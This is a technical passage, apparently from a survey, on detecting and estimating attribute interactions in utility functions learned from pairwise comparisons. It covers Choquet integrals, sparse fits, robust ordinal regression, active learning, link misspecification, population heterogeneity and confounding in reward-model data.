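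Probabilities of 73% and 27% correspond to log-odds of 1 and −1, so the coefficient of detail is −1, from the second row. In the first row, the coefficients of detail and of the product must sum to 1, so the product's coefficient is 2. The coefficient of correctness is 1, from the third row. Multiplying the differences in correctness and detail would not work, because that product is 0 in all three rows and keeps its sign when the two replies swap places, whereas the log-odds must change sign.

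Without the product column, the first two rows have the same inputs, so the additive weight of detail depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collected. With equal numbers, the weight is zero, as before. If 80% are between correct replies, people choose the detailed reply in 64% of the two kinds combined, and the weight becomes 0.57. If 80% are between wrong replies, the weight becomes −0.57.

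The coefficient of detail in the interacting model is the effect of detail when correctness is 0, so it depends on how the developer codes correctness. If the developer codes wrong replies as −½ and correct ones as ½, the same utility function has a coefficient of 0 for detail, but its coefficient for the product is still 2.

Interactions take more data to estimate than single effects. Suppose the developer collects 100 comparisons between correct replies and 100 between wrong ones, and people choose as in the table. The estimated interaction is then 2, with a standard error of about 0.32. If detail had the same effect on both kinds of reply, the developer could pool all 200 comparisons, and the standard error of that effect would be about half as large. Estimating the interaction as precisely would take four times as many comparisons. In a small sample, people may choose the detailed reply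 in every comparison between correct replies. The fit then keeps improving as the coefficient grows, so the regression has no finite solution. A penalty on large coefficients prevents this and can also help select interactions.

### A sparse fit over all possible groups

Herin and colleagues include every group of attributes in the model and use a penalty to remove most of them. Their data are pairs in which the person prefers x to y, and possibly pairs that the person finds equally good. The unknowns are the Möbius masses m(S), and F is the multilinear utility or the Choquet integral. Each preference becomes a constraint:

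F(x) − F(y) + ε ≥ δ, with ε ≥ 0

Here δ is a small positive threshold that separates preference from indifference, and the slack ε is the amount by which the model falls short of it. For two equally good options, the slack is the absolute difference between their values. The masses must sum to 1, which fixes the scale. The method then minimizes

Σ ε + λ Σ |m(S)|

where the first sum covers all the examples and the second covers only groups of two or more attributes. The second sum is an L1 penalty, meaning a penalty on absolute values, and λ sets its strength. Single attributes carry no penalty, so the model gives up interactions first. Unlike the logistic loss, slack costs nothing once the preferred option leads by δ, and the model assigns no probabilities to choices.

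The preference for balance shows how the penalty works. Suppose a person ranks (0.5, 0.5) above both (1, 0) and (0, 1), F is a Choquet integral and δ = 0.1. The balanced option is always worth 0.5 because the masses sum to 1. The other two options are worth m(1) and m(2). Without an interaction, m(1) and m(2) sum to 1 and the total slack is at least 0.2. Moving mass from the single attributes to the pair reduces the total slack by the same amount but adds a penalty of λ per unit moved. If λ is below 1, the best solution gives the pair a mass of 0.2 and each attribute 0.4, which satisfies both comparisons. If λ is above 1, the pair gets exactly 0 and a total slack of 0.2 remains. With ten copies of each comparison, the pair would keep its mass of 0.2 for any λ below 10.

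A penalty on squared masses would shrink the interaction without removing it, because the square of a small mass adds almost nothing to the penalty. In the example, a squared penalty with λ = 10 leaves the pair with a mass of 0.05.

Absolute values are harder to optimize than squares. A linear program can handle them by splitting each mass into a positive and a negative part, but it then needs variables for all 2ⁿ groups. Herin and colleagues instead use iteratively reweighted least squares, which relies on the identity

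|m| = the minimum over z > 0 of ½(m²/z + z)

The minimum occurs at z = |m|. If z stays fixed, the penalty on m is a square, so the method alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Set z to 1 for every group and find the best masses under the squared penalty.
2. Set each z to the size of the mass just found, with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero.
3. Discard masses smaller than 0.00001 and solve again with the new values of z.
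4. Repeat until the masses barely change.

If one mass is 0.5 and another is 0.001 after a round, the squared penalty on the second is then 500 times heavier. Small masses therefore shrink towards zero, while large ones remain.

Each round also has an equivalent dual problem, with one variable per example and one for the constraint that the masses sum to 1. With 500 examples and 22 attributes, the dual has 501 variables instead of more than four million masses. It uses the terms of the utility function only through inner products between options. In the first round, all interactions carry the same penalty, so a kernel can compute these products without listing the groups. This doesn't work in later rounds, where the penalties are unequal, but by then the method has discarded the negligible masses.

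In the simulations described earlier, with 500 noisy training examples each, the linear program found no solution with more than 17 attributes. The reweighted method fitted models with 22 attributes in under 450 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. Where both methods worked, they made similar numbers of errors. Errors rose with the number of attributes, since the number of examples stayed at 500, and were higher for the multilinear utility than for the Choquet integral.

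With twelve attributes, the sparse method was again more accurate than the k-additive models. It got 4% of new comparisons wrong, against 17% for a 2-additive model and 23% for a 3-additive one. It was slower with eight attributes, taking 28 seconds against little more than 1, but faster with sixteen, taking 188 seconds against about 345. The speed result with sixteen attributes may not apply to k-additive models in general. The 2-additive and 3-additive fits took almost exactly the same time, which suggests that the solver still included all 65,535 masses and forced most of them to zero. A program that handled only the 136 masses of the 2-additive model might be much faster.

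None of these fits guarantees that the capacity is monotone. Full monotonicity requires n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ constraints, and each would add a variable to the dual problem, so the dual would lose its advantage. Herin and colleagues return to the linear program in this case, solve it without the constraints, add those that the solution violates and repeat. The averages show how few constraints this takes:

| Attributes | Possible constraints | Constraints added | Time, adding as needed | Time, all included |
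|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 192 | 3 | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| 9 | 2,304 | 2 | 4 s | 18 s |
| 12 | 24,576 | 152 | 61 s | 1,213 s |
| 15 | 245,760 | 2,778 | 3,449 s | no result |

In the last test, the simulated person valued each option by the average of its best and worst scores. The researchers fitted a model with both minimum and maximum interactions and penalized each kind separately. As the penalty increased, the other terms gradually dropped out until only the overall minimum and maximum remained.

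The conditions in all these experiments favoured the method, because the simulated preferences depended on only a few terms of the kinds it fitted, and the options' scores were known.

### Other methods and what they assume

Tehrani and Hüllermeier's choquistic regression replaces the weighted sum in logistic regression with a Choquet integral. Applied to a comparison, it sets the log-odds of choosing A over B to γ(C(A) − C(B)), where C is the Choquet integral and γ is a positive scale factor. Choquet values lie between 0 and 1, so without γ the model could never predict a choice with a probability above 73%. Because the model is probabilistic, it can account for a person who sometimes chooses the worse option.

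*A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (2021) makes the same replacement in a model with a probit link. The paper argues for the Choquet integral on the grounds that arbitrary flexible interactions generally make the utility function non-monotone, whereas a capacity ensures monotonicity. Monotonicity protects against implausible results if the developer knows that more of every attribute is better. It is a drawback when an attribute's effect changes sign, as when detail makes a correct reply better but a wrong reply worse.

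*Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) limits the number of weights by using 2-additive capacities, a compromise between a weighted sum, which is too simple, and a full capacity, which is too hard to elicit.

In *Unstructuring User Preferences* (2012, originally from 2005), Domshlak and Joachims assume much less about the form of the utility function. They start from qualitative statements of preference and describe their method as the first non-parametric one to be both efficient and semantically sound. For n two-valued attributes, their utility function has 4ⁿ terms, one for every set of attribute values, which is more than a million for ten attributes. They fit it with a support vector machine, using a kernel to keep the computation manageable. The support vector machine finds the function with the smallest squared weights that still separates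 preferred options from rejected ones by a margin.

A function fitted with the squared penalty is hard to interpret. Ten two-valued attributes give only 1,024 distinct options, so many different sets of weights reproduce the same choices. The squared penalty favours sets that spread the weight over overlapping terms, because one weight of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the penalty while two weights of 0.2 add only 0.08 in total. This may not matter to a developer who wants accurate predictions, but the L1 penalty would be better for one who wants a short list of interactions to check.

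Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012), in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, represent rankings with sums over overlapping groups of attributes. Their intended application is online recommendation, where each interaction with the user should last at most a quarter of a second and the whole session at most twenty minutes. Conditional preference networks, a common tool for such systems, record rules such as "red wine with meat, white wine with fish". These networks make it easy to find the best option, but simple ones cannot represent most complete rankings, while sums over groups can.

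Bigot and colleagues' main learning result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) learner that runs in polynomial time, provided that the developer knows a fixed limit on the size of the groups of interacting attributes. A PAC learner finds, with high probability, a function that makes few errors on new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. The size limit matters because the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. The guarantee does not cover options unlike those in the training data.

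Bresson and colleagues' neural networks for hierarchical Choquet integrals require even more advance knowledge, since the developer must specify which attributes combine at each stage. In return, Kazmierczak and colleagues point out, exact formulas give each input's contribution to the output, which general-purpose tools for explaining neural networks can only approximate. But training is less dependable than for a single Choquet integral. The weights of one stage multiply the outputs of another, so the loss is no longer convex and the result can depend on the starting point.

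### Predicting only where the fitting models agree

Each of these methods returns a single utility function, although many others may fit the choices equally well. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the problem with four attributes that a person ranks individually, from the fourth (best) to the first (worst). Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 for the first to fourth attributes fit this ranking, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. An option with attributes 1 and 4 beats one with attributes 2 and 3 by 6 to 5 under the first set of values but loses by 6 to 7 under the second, and the person's ranking is not enough to determine which prediction is right.

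Robust ordinal regression avoids such arbitrary choices by keeping every utility function that fits the data. It predicts that A is better than B only if all of these functions rank A higher. If they disagree, it makes no prediction. For a given list of terms, a linear program can check whether they all rank A higher by finding the smallest value of u(A) − u(B) among them and testing whether it is above zero. In the example, every fitting function ranks the option with attributes 3 and 4 above the one with attributes 1 and 2, so the method predicts that preference. Charnetski and Soland proposed a less strict approach in 1978, which predicts whichever option the larger proportion of fitting functions ranks higher.

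Which terms to include can also be uncertain. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, consider a person who has only said that attribute 1 alone is better than attribute 2 alone. A model with only a positive value for attribute 1 fits this preference, and so does a model with only a negative value for attribute 2. The first predicts that having both attributes is better than having neither, and the second predicts that it is worse. Adding terms to a model that fits always gives another model that fits, but it can reduce the number of safe predictions and never increase it. Gilbert and colleagues therefore keep only the simplest models, preferring those whose largest interacting group is smallest, then those with the fewest terms, and then those whose groups have the smallest total size.

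In the 2022 version, called cautious learning, an algorithm looks for comparisons that the current terms cannot explain together, then adds an interaction term that resolves the conflict. For example, a person prefers a correct, detailed reply to a correct, short one, but a wrong, short reply to a wrong, detailed one. If correct and detailed are each coded as 1, and wrong and short as 0, the preferred reply minus the rejected one gives a difference in detail of 1 in the first comparison and -1 in the second. The difference in correctness is 0 in both. A model with only these two terms therefore gives utility differences that sum to 0, although both should be positive. The product of correctness and detail differs by 1 in the first comparison and 0 in the second, so adding it as a term removes the contradiction.

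Gilbert and colleagues show that a kernel can find the smallest workable group size in polynomial time. For two-valued attributes, the kernel only counts the groups of attributes, up to the chosen size, that two options have in common. For example, two options that share three attributes have six groups of one or two attributes in common. Finding the smallest number of terms, however, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

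In simulations with eight two-valued attributes, the robust method learned from 66 to about 400 comparisons. More than 85% of its predictions were correct at almost every sample size, excluding pairs with equal ratings. It made fewer predictions than linear regression and a support vector machine, which made a prediction for every pair but were always less accurate. The number of predictions did not rise steadily with the data, because a new comparison sometimes required the method to allow larger groups, which left more functions in the set. The 2022 tests, with five attributes, showed the same trade-off, and the robust method's advantage in accuracy was larger when the simulated preferences contained more interactions.

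Gilbert and colleagues also used film ratings from 50 users of the film database IMDb, with eight features for the films' genres:

| Method | Pairs predicted | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ordinal regression | 60% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Linear regression | 100% | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

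Precision is the share of predictions that were correct, recall is the share of real preferences that the method predicted correctly, and the F1 score combines the two. Any prediction about two films with the same rating counts as an error, so the robust method gained precision at least partly by making no prediction about ties. The support vector machine made a prediction for every pair, so its precision and recall together imply that about 40% of the pairs were ties. It chose the right film in 92% of the remaining pairs. Making no prediction about ties may be useful, but the higher precision does not show that the robust method was better at recognizing real preferences. The paper also describes the amount of training data inconsistently, as 90% of a set of 45 to 100 films and as 5 to 10 films per user.

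Noise is a more basic difficulty, because the method requires every fitting function to agree with every recorded choice. If the person in the running example compares the same two replies ten times and chooses the detailed one seven times, no utility function fits all ten choices. Gilbert and colleagues leave handling errors in the data to future work. A partial ranking is also not enough to train an AI system, since a reward model must score every output. A developer could still use the ranking to find comparisons that the existing choices do not settle, and ask a person about them.

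### Choosing which comparisons to ask about

Active learning uses the answers so far to choose the next comparison. One common method fits a support vector machine and asks about the pair that lies closest to its decision boundary, where the model is least sure which option the person prefers. Another method, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, keeps a probability distribution over utility functions and asks the question with the largest value of

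(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the utility function were known)

The second term removes questions whose answers would be mostly noise. Suppose two utility functions are equally plausible. If both predict that the person will choose A half the time, the answer is completely uncertain but provides no information about which function is right. If one predicts 73% and the other 27%, the answer is just as uncertain beforehand but provides 0.16 bits. With predictions of 95% and 5%, it provides about 0.71 bits.

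These calculations depend on the family of functions that the developer allows. A linear model represents each comparison by the differences in attributes, so it represents a choice between a detailed and a short reply the same way whether both replies are correct or both are wrong. After the person answers one of these questions, a linear active learner treats the other as a near repeat, although the two answers together would reveal the interaction between detail and correctness.

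Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated the effect of such mismatches between the fitted model family and a person's preferences in moral decisions, such as which patient should receive a kidney. Most of their simulated people had linear utilities over three to fifteen attributes, with random weights between −1 and 1. Each person answered 5 to 50 comparisons, and the researchers always fitted a linear support vector machine to the answers. They measured how often it predicted the person's choice in 1,000 new comparisons, averaged over 50 simulated people. At each step, two active learning methods each picked the best of 1,000 random comparisons to ask, while the baseline asked a random one. Both active methods beat the baseline in every setting when the person's utility was linear, stable and free of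 noise.

In the most relevant test, the simulated person's utility also contained products of two attributes. For instance, someone might give more weight to a patient's dependents if the patient is young. Accuracy fell as the number of products rose. When there were far fewer products than attributes, both active methods could still do better than random questions after 30 comparisons. With more products, they did about as well as random questions. All three approaches fitted linear models, so better questions could at most lead them to the best linear approximation of the person's utility.

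Keswani and colleagues tested two other kinds of misspecification. In one, the person followed a shallow decision tree, such as a rule that favours patients over 50 whatever their exact age. With many attributes, the Bayesian method was slightly more accurate than random questions after 30 comparisons. With few attributes, both active methods were often only as accurate as random questions, or less accurate. In the other test, the person used attributes that the model did not have. As more attributes were missing, accuracy fell and the advantage of active learning shrank.

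Active learning could do worse than asking random questions when the person changed their mind. The person could switch to a single attribute, from a single attribute to all of them, or to entirely new weights. With five attributes, the Bayesian method often recovered well. After an early switch to the most important attribute, it overtook random questions within about ten comparisons. With ten attributes and a switch after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse, because they kept choosing questions based on outdated answers. They performed better after smaller changes, such as a switch to the four most important attributes.

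The effect of noise depended on where it arose. If the person computed stable utilities but made random errors when comparing them, the Bayesian method outperformed random questions even at high levels of noise, while the other active method did so only at low levels. If the person's weights varied from question to question, both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every level of noise.

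Keswani and colleagues suggest allowing interactions by default, using a penalty to remove those the person does not use, and giving less weight to early answers. They did not test these suggestions in their simulations, and they note that choosing questions efficiently becomes harder with a larger family of functions. A developer who suspects an interaction but can only fit a linear model while collecting data can, as a simple precaution, ask some questions in matched pairs. For example, one question could compare a detailed reply with a short one when both are correct, and another could do the same when both are wrong. A model with a product term can then be fitted to both answers, even if selecting questions with the linear model would not have produced that pair.

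## What choices can and cannot reveal about an interaction

Even a precise estimate of an interaction may not describe what anyone wants. The same choices may fit an additive utility on a different scale or with a different link function. They may also come from people whose utilities are each additive but differ. Some datasets contain too few combinations of attributes to estimate the interaction.

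### Order and scale

Suppose a person ranks options by the product of two positive attributes, x and y. This looks like a clear interaction, since raising x adds more when y is high. But log(xy) = log x + log y, and the logarithm is an increasing function, so an additive utility ranks all the options in the same order. Other transformations even make the interaction negative:

| Option (x, y) | xy | log₂x + log₂y | −1/(xy) |
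|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | −0.25 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

If the person always takes the better option, all three functions predict the same choices. The interaction in xy is cardinal, meaning it depends on the size of utility differences and disappears under some increasing transformation of utility. An interaction is ordinal if no increasing transformation can remove it.

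Preference reversals, such as preferring detail in correct replies but not in wrong ones, are the simplest ordinal interactions. The product xy also produces reversals if x can be negative, because raising y lowers the utility when x is negative.

Some ordinal interactions involve no reversal. Suppose a person's ranking of replies by clarity and completeness follows these invented utilities:

| | Low completeness | Medium completeness | High completeness |
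|---|---|---|---|
| Low clarity | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium clarity | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| High clarity | 4 | 6 | 8 |

More clarity is always better, and so is more completeness, but no additive utility f(clarity) + g(completeness) gives this order. The person prefers low clarity with medium completeness to medium clarity with low completeness (2 against 1), and medium clarity with high completeness to high clarity with medium completeness (7 against 6). If the utility were additive, summing these two inequalities would cancel the medium levels and leave f(low) + g(high) > f(high) + g(low). But the person prefers high clarity with low completeness to low clarity with high completeness (4 against 3).

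This violates double cancellation, one of a family of cancellation conditions. In general, an additive utility fits a finite set of noise-free strict preferences unless, in some collection of them with repeats allowed, every attribute level appears equally often among the winners and the losers. With two levels per attribute and no reversals, an additive utility always fits, so the developer needs at least three levels of each attribute to find a violation like the one above.

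Choices between lotteries can also reveal cardinal interactions, as with the earlier gambles over replies. Suppose one coin toss gives (1, 1) or (2, 2) and another gives (1, 2) or (2, 1). The first has the higher expected utility under xy (2.5 against 2), the two are equal under the logarithmic utility, and the second is better under −1/(xy). But these choices reveal interactions only on the utility scale that governs risky choices. A person might prefer the second toss out of general caution, because it rules out the worst outcome, (1, 1).

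Noisy choices provide similar information without lotteries if the choice probability depends only on the utility difference. With a logistic link and utility xy, the person chooses (2, 1) over (1, 1) 73% of the time and (2, 2) over (1, 2) 88% of the time. With the logarithmic utility, both figures are 73%. The frequencies therefore show whether x matters more when y is high, but the size of the interaction depends on the link function.

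### The wrong link function

Suppose each of two attributes adds 1 to utility, having both adds 2, and the true link is probit. A developer compares each improved option with an option that has neither attribute and analyses the results with a logistic model:

| Option compared with neither attribute | Utility difference | Chosen | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attribute only | 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 |
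| Second attribute only | 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 |
| Both attributes | 2 | 97.7% | 3.76 |

If choices follow a probit link but the developer fits a logistic model, the estimated interaction is 3.76 − 1.67 − 1.67 = 0.42, although the utility is additive. The normal distribution has thinner tails than the logistic, so the log-odds more than double when the utility difference doubles. If the true link is logistic and the developer assumes probit, the same utilities give an interaction of −0.05. More data will not correct the error and will only make the spurious interaction look more certain. With about 1,300 comparisons of each kind, the estimate of 0.42 is about two standard errors from zero.

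The problem shows up in comparisons between the improved options. The logistic model with the interaction predicts that people choose both attributes over the first alone 89% of the time, because the log-odds differ by 2.09. The true figure is 84%, because the utility difference is again 1. The developer would never see this discrepancy if every question included the option with neither attribute.

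Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, fitting it minimizes the average divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so the result depends on which pairs are compared and how often. In the probit example, the logistic interaction is 0.42 if all comparisons involve the option with neither attribute, but exactly 0 if the developer compares all six pairs equally often.

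Another approach is to estimate the link function as well. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) trains a language model without assuming a particular link. One of his methods pairs each candidate policy with the increasing link that makes the observed choices most probable under that policy. He warns that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the trained policy.

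When the link is unknown, utility differences are known only up to an increasing transformation, which could in principle create or remove an interaction. Kallus shows that comparisons among three replies can restrict this transformation to multiplication by a constant. If A is better than B by s, and B is better than C by t, then A is better than C by s + t. A transformation m that preserves this relation must satisfy m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t). The argument requires comparisons with many different values of s and arbitrarily small values of t. Four replies with two-level attributes do not provide these, but replies that vary continuously might.

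### A synergy that no individual has

People can also disagree about which attributes matter. Suppose half of them have logit weights of (4, 0) for two attributes and the other half have (0, 4). Everyone's utility is additive. When an option has only the first attribute and the alternative has neither, half the people choose it 98% of the time and the other half 50%. The pooled figure is 74%, with log-odds of 1.05, and the second attribute gives the same result. When the option has both attributes, everyone chooses it 98% of the time, and the log-odds are 4. The apparent synergy is

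4 − 1.05 − 1.05 = 1.90

The spurious interaction arises because the logistic function flattens near 0 and 1. Averaging probabilities across people who disagree pulls the log-odds towards zero, and these people disagree about the single attributes. If instead half the people have weights of (4, 4) and the other half (0, 0), the pooled log-odds are 1.05 for each attribute and 1.10 for both, so the attributes appear redundant by 1.0. The average weights are (2, 2) in both populations, so even the sign of the spurious interaction depends on whether people who value one attribute also tend to value the other.

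AI alignment research has mostly examined the related problem of recovering a population's average utility. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give an example with two options. If 70% of people prefer the first by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer the second by 10, the second option's average utility is higher by 2.3. But the first option wins 51% of comparisons, so a logistic model fitted to the pooled choices ranks it higher.

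When differences between options follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to a weighted average of people's individual weights, in which each person counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. People with the strongest preferences therefore have the least influence on the fitted weights, because their choices vary least. A choice that someone makes 98% of the time has a variance of about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for one they make half the time.

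Adding respondents does not solve this problem if they remain anonymous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that average rewards cannot, in general, be learned from anonymous comparisons. It also finds that the result of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), anonymous binary choices identify the overall direction of preference but not some of the distinctions behind the disagreement.

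The sign estimator uses only that direction. It replaces the logistic loss with a count of wrong predictions, so the fitted utility should rank the majority's choice first in each pair. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, with every deviation as common as its opposite. Without symmetry, the majority can choose the option with the lower average utility, as in the example with 70% and 30%.

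Researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 synthetic personas based on survey answers from real people. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs, and the researchers fitted a linear utility to each persona. They then simulated choices and used them to estimate the average weights. The angle between the estimated and true weights was 63° for the standard method and 41° for the sign estimator. Disagreement with the choices implied by average utility fell from 12% to 8%, even though the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. These figures measure how well each method recovers a simulated average, not how well it predicts real people's choices.

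The population with weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) satisfies symmetry, since the deviations from (2, 2) are (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so the sign estimator would recover the right order. But the majority only ranks both attributes above either one, and either one above neither. That order is consistent with a positive interaction, a modest negative one or none. The sign estimator discards the choice frequencies, which avoids the spurious estimate of 1.9 but also loses the information needed to measure a cardinal interaction.

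### Attributes that move together

Now suppose that every correct reply in the data is detailed and every wrong one is short. In the running example, people choose the correct, detailed reply 88% of the time, which implies a utility difference of 2. The coefficients of correctness, detail and their product must then sum to 2. The true values of 1, −1 and 2 fit, but so do 2, 0 and 0, or 0, 2 and 0. The first two solutions predict that people would choose a correct, short reply over a wrong, detailed one 88% of the time, while the third predicts 12%. A penalty on interactions would set the product's coefficient to zero, but the choices don't support that result.

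If the developer adds correct, short replies to the data, they can learn that correctness alone is worth 1 and that detail adds 1 to a correct reply. But the data still contain no wrong, detailed replies, so the developer cannot tell whether the second effect comes from detail itself or from its interaction with correctness.

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, show that coverage matters even without interactions. They consider linear utilities with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If answers contain no noise, the number of random comparisons needed to predict new choices of the same kind grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but recovering the weights can be impossible. If one option in each pair is better on every attribute, everyone chooses it, and weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical data.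 Such comparisons also cannot reveal an interaction with a non-negative coefficient, since an option with higher scores on two attributes also has a higher product.

Noise can help here if the developer knows its form, because they can then infer utility differences from choice frequencies. With Bradley-Terry noise, the developer can learn the weights efficiently as long as the differences between options vary enough in every direction. This condition fails when correctness and detail always change together, because the differences then vary in only one direction.

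Ge and colleagues also show that a developer who designs the questions can recover linear weights, with or without noise. Without noise, the number of questions needed for m attributes and an error of ε grows like m log(√m/ε). The method assumes the developer can construct options with any required difference in attributes. This assumption fails for a model with interactions, because the developer cannot change the product of correctness and detail while holding both fixed.

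Causal inference provides a more general account of coverage. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and the two replies as a treatment, and the person's choice as its outcome. Their conditions for predicting choices between new replies are:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those replies.
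- Unconfoundedness: which prompts and replies people see is unrelated to their preferences.
- Latent sufficiency: a set of underlying attributes captures everything about the text that affects its reward.
- Latent positivity: every combination of those attributes has some chance of appearing in the data.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Of these, latent positivity fails when all correct replies are detailed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of complete replies, which are seldom concise.

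Both replies answer the same prompt, so any additive effect of the prompt's attributes cancels in the comparison, and these attributes can influence choices only through interactions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that such interactions are common. For example, the ideal reply is probably more concise for a summary than for creative writing. If the reward for conciseness z is −(z − γ)², where the ideal level γ depends on the task, then its expansion contains the term 2γz, an interaction between task and conciseness.

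They tested the effect of correlated attributes on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated replies with scores for truthfulness and instruction following. The simulated reward was ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction following, and the reward model saw only the text and the resulting choices. One test set had the same correlation between the two scores as the training data, and the other had a negative correlation:

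| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem barely shows up on the ordinary test set. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is closest to normal practice. The simulated reward was additive. An interaction would probably be harder to learn, because its estimate depends on the rare combinations.

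Confounding can create an interaction even when every combination of features appears in the data. Suppose medical experts value detail at +1 on every topic, other people value it at −1, and people write their own prompts. If experts write 80% of the medical prompts and 20% of the others, the pooled effect of detail is 0.57 for medical prompts and −0.57 for the rest. A model fitted to the pooled choices would therefore have an interaction of 1.1 between topic and detail, although nobody values detail differently depending on the topic.

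Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied a similar case using comparisons that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the simulated user's objective matched the type of prompt in every training example, all three of their reward models scored below 55% on examples where the two did not match. Accuracy improved when the training data contained more mismatched examples. A network designed to ignore the type of prompt also improved accuracy, but could not make up for the lack of mismatched examples.

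### Question designs

For two attributes with two levels each, the most useful design is the matched pair of questions described earlier. One compares the first attribute alone with neither, and the other compares both attributes with the second alone. If utility is additive, the utility difference is the same in both questions, so the choice frequencies should match under any link function. They should also match in a mixed population if each person's utility is additive. The frequencies match in the probit example (84% in both questions) and in the population with weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) (74% in both). They don't match for detail, which is preferred 73% of the time in correct replies and 27% of the time in wrong ones.

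For this test, the same people should answer both questions, or the developer should assign the questions at random, since otherwise confounding can produce a gap. The amount of noise must also be similar in both questions. If people make more mistakes when both replies are long, their choices move towards 50% and detail appears to weaken the effect of the other attribute. Matching frequencies do not prove that everyone's preferences are additive, because positive interactions in some people can cancel negative ones in others.

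The developer needs several answers from each person to distinguish disagreement from noise. Suppose people choose twice between an option with only the first attribute and one with neither. In the mixed population, 73% of people would give the same answer both times. If everyone instead had the pooled probability of 74%, 62% would.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeated comparisons are needed to rank options by average utility. Their simplest method estimates the difference in utility between two options for each person, keeps each estimate within known limits, and averages the results. The limits bias the estimates, and the required number of repeats grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between average utilities. With better methods, the number grows in proportion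 to log(1/Δ), and no method can improve on that rate. Halving the gap with these methods adds a fixed number of repeats instead of quadrupling the total.

One of these methods corrects the estimated log-odds for small samples. If a person chooses the same option in all four repeats, the usual estimate is infinite, and the correction replaces it with 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ ≈ 2.08. The theory assumes that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they chose. Existing datasets also contain few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that an early release from LM Arena, a website where users compare language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user.

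Collecting richer answers may be an alternative to collecting repeated ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that binary choices can be insufficient when groups have different preferences and suggest collecting ternary feedback.

Poor coverage can be fixed by deliberately producing the missing replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and replies at random across a representative population and controlling attributes directly, instead of relying on whatever users and models happen to write. In the running example, the developer could ask a language model to write a short and a detailed version of both a correct and a wrong answer, then show all four to the same people. By adding intermediate levels of correctness and detail, the developer could also check the cancellation conditions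 and estimate the link function.

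## Interactions in people's moral choices

Researchers have asked people millions of questions about whom a self-driving car should spare and which patient should receive a kidney, partly to build AI systems that would decide such cases the way people think is right. The researchers controlled the attributes in these questions and can use the answers to look for interactions in the preferences that real people express. But most of the models they have fitted to the answers have no interaction terms.

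### Linear models and whole profiles

The largest set of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website with dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dilemma involves two groups, drawn from twenty types of character such as a girl, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog. The car kills one group if it stays in its lane and the other if it swerves. Some dilemmas also show whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The site had collected over 30 million responses from over three million people by October 2017, according to *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*.

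*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2018) and *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim et al., 2018) both use linear utility models, trained on these responses, to predict the judgments of individuals and groups. In a linear model, a girl adds the same amount to her group's value regardless of who stands next to her or whether the group is crossing legally.

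Kim and colleagues' hierarchical Bayesian model estimates weights for each person but pulls them towards the group's. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, compared this approach with deep neural networks, using simulated participants. The networks predicted better when the Bayesian model's assumptions did not match how the participants chose. Because the participants were simulated, this result shows only that misspecification reduces accuracy, not that real people's preferences contain interactions.

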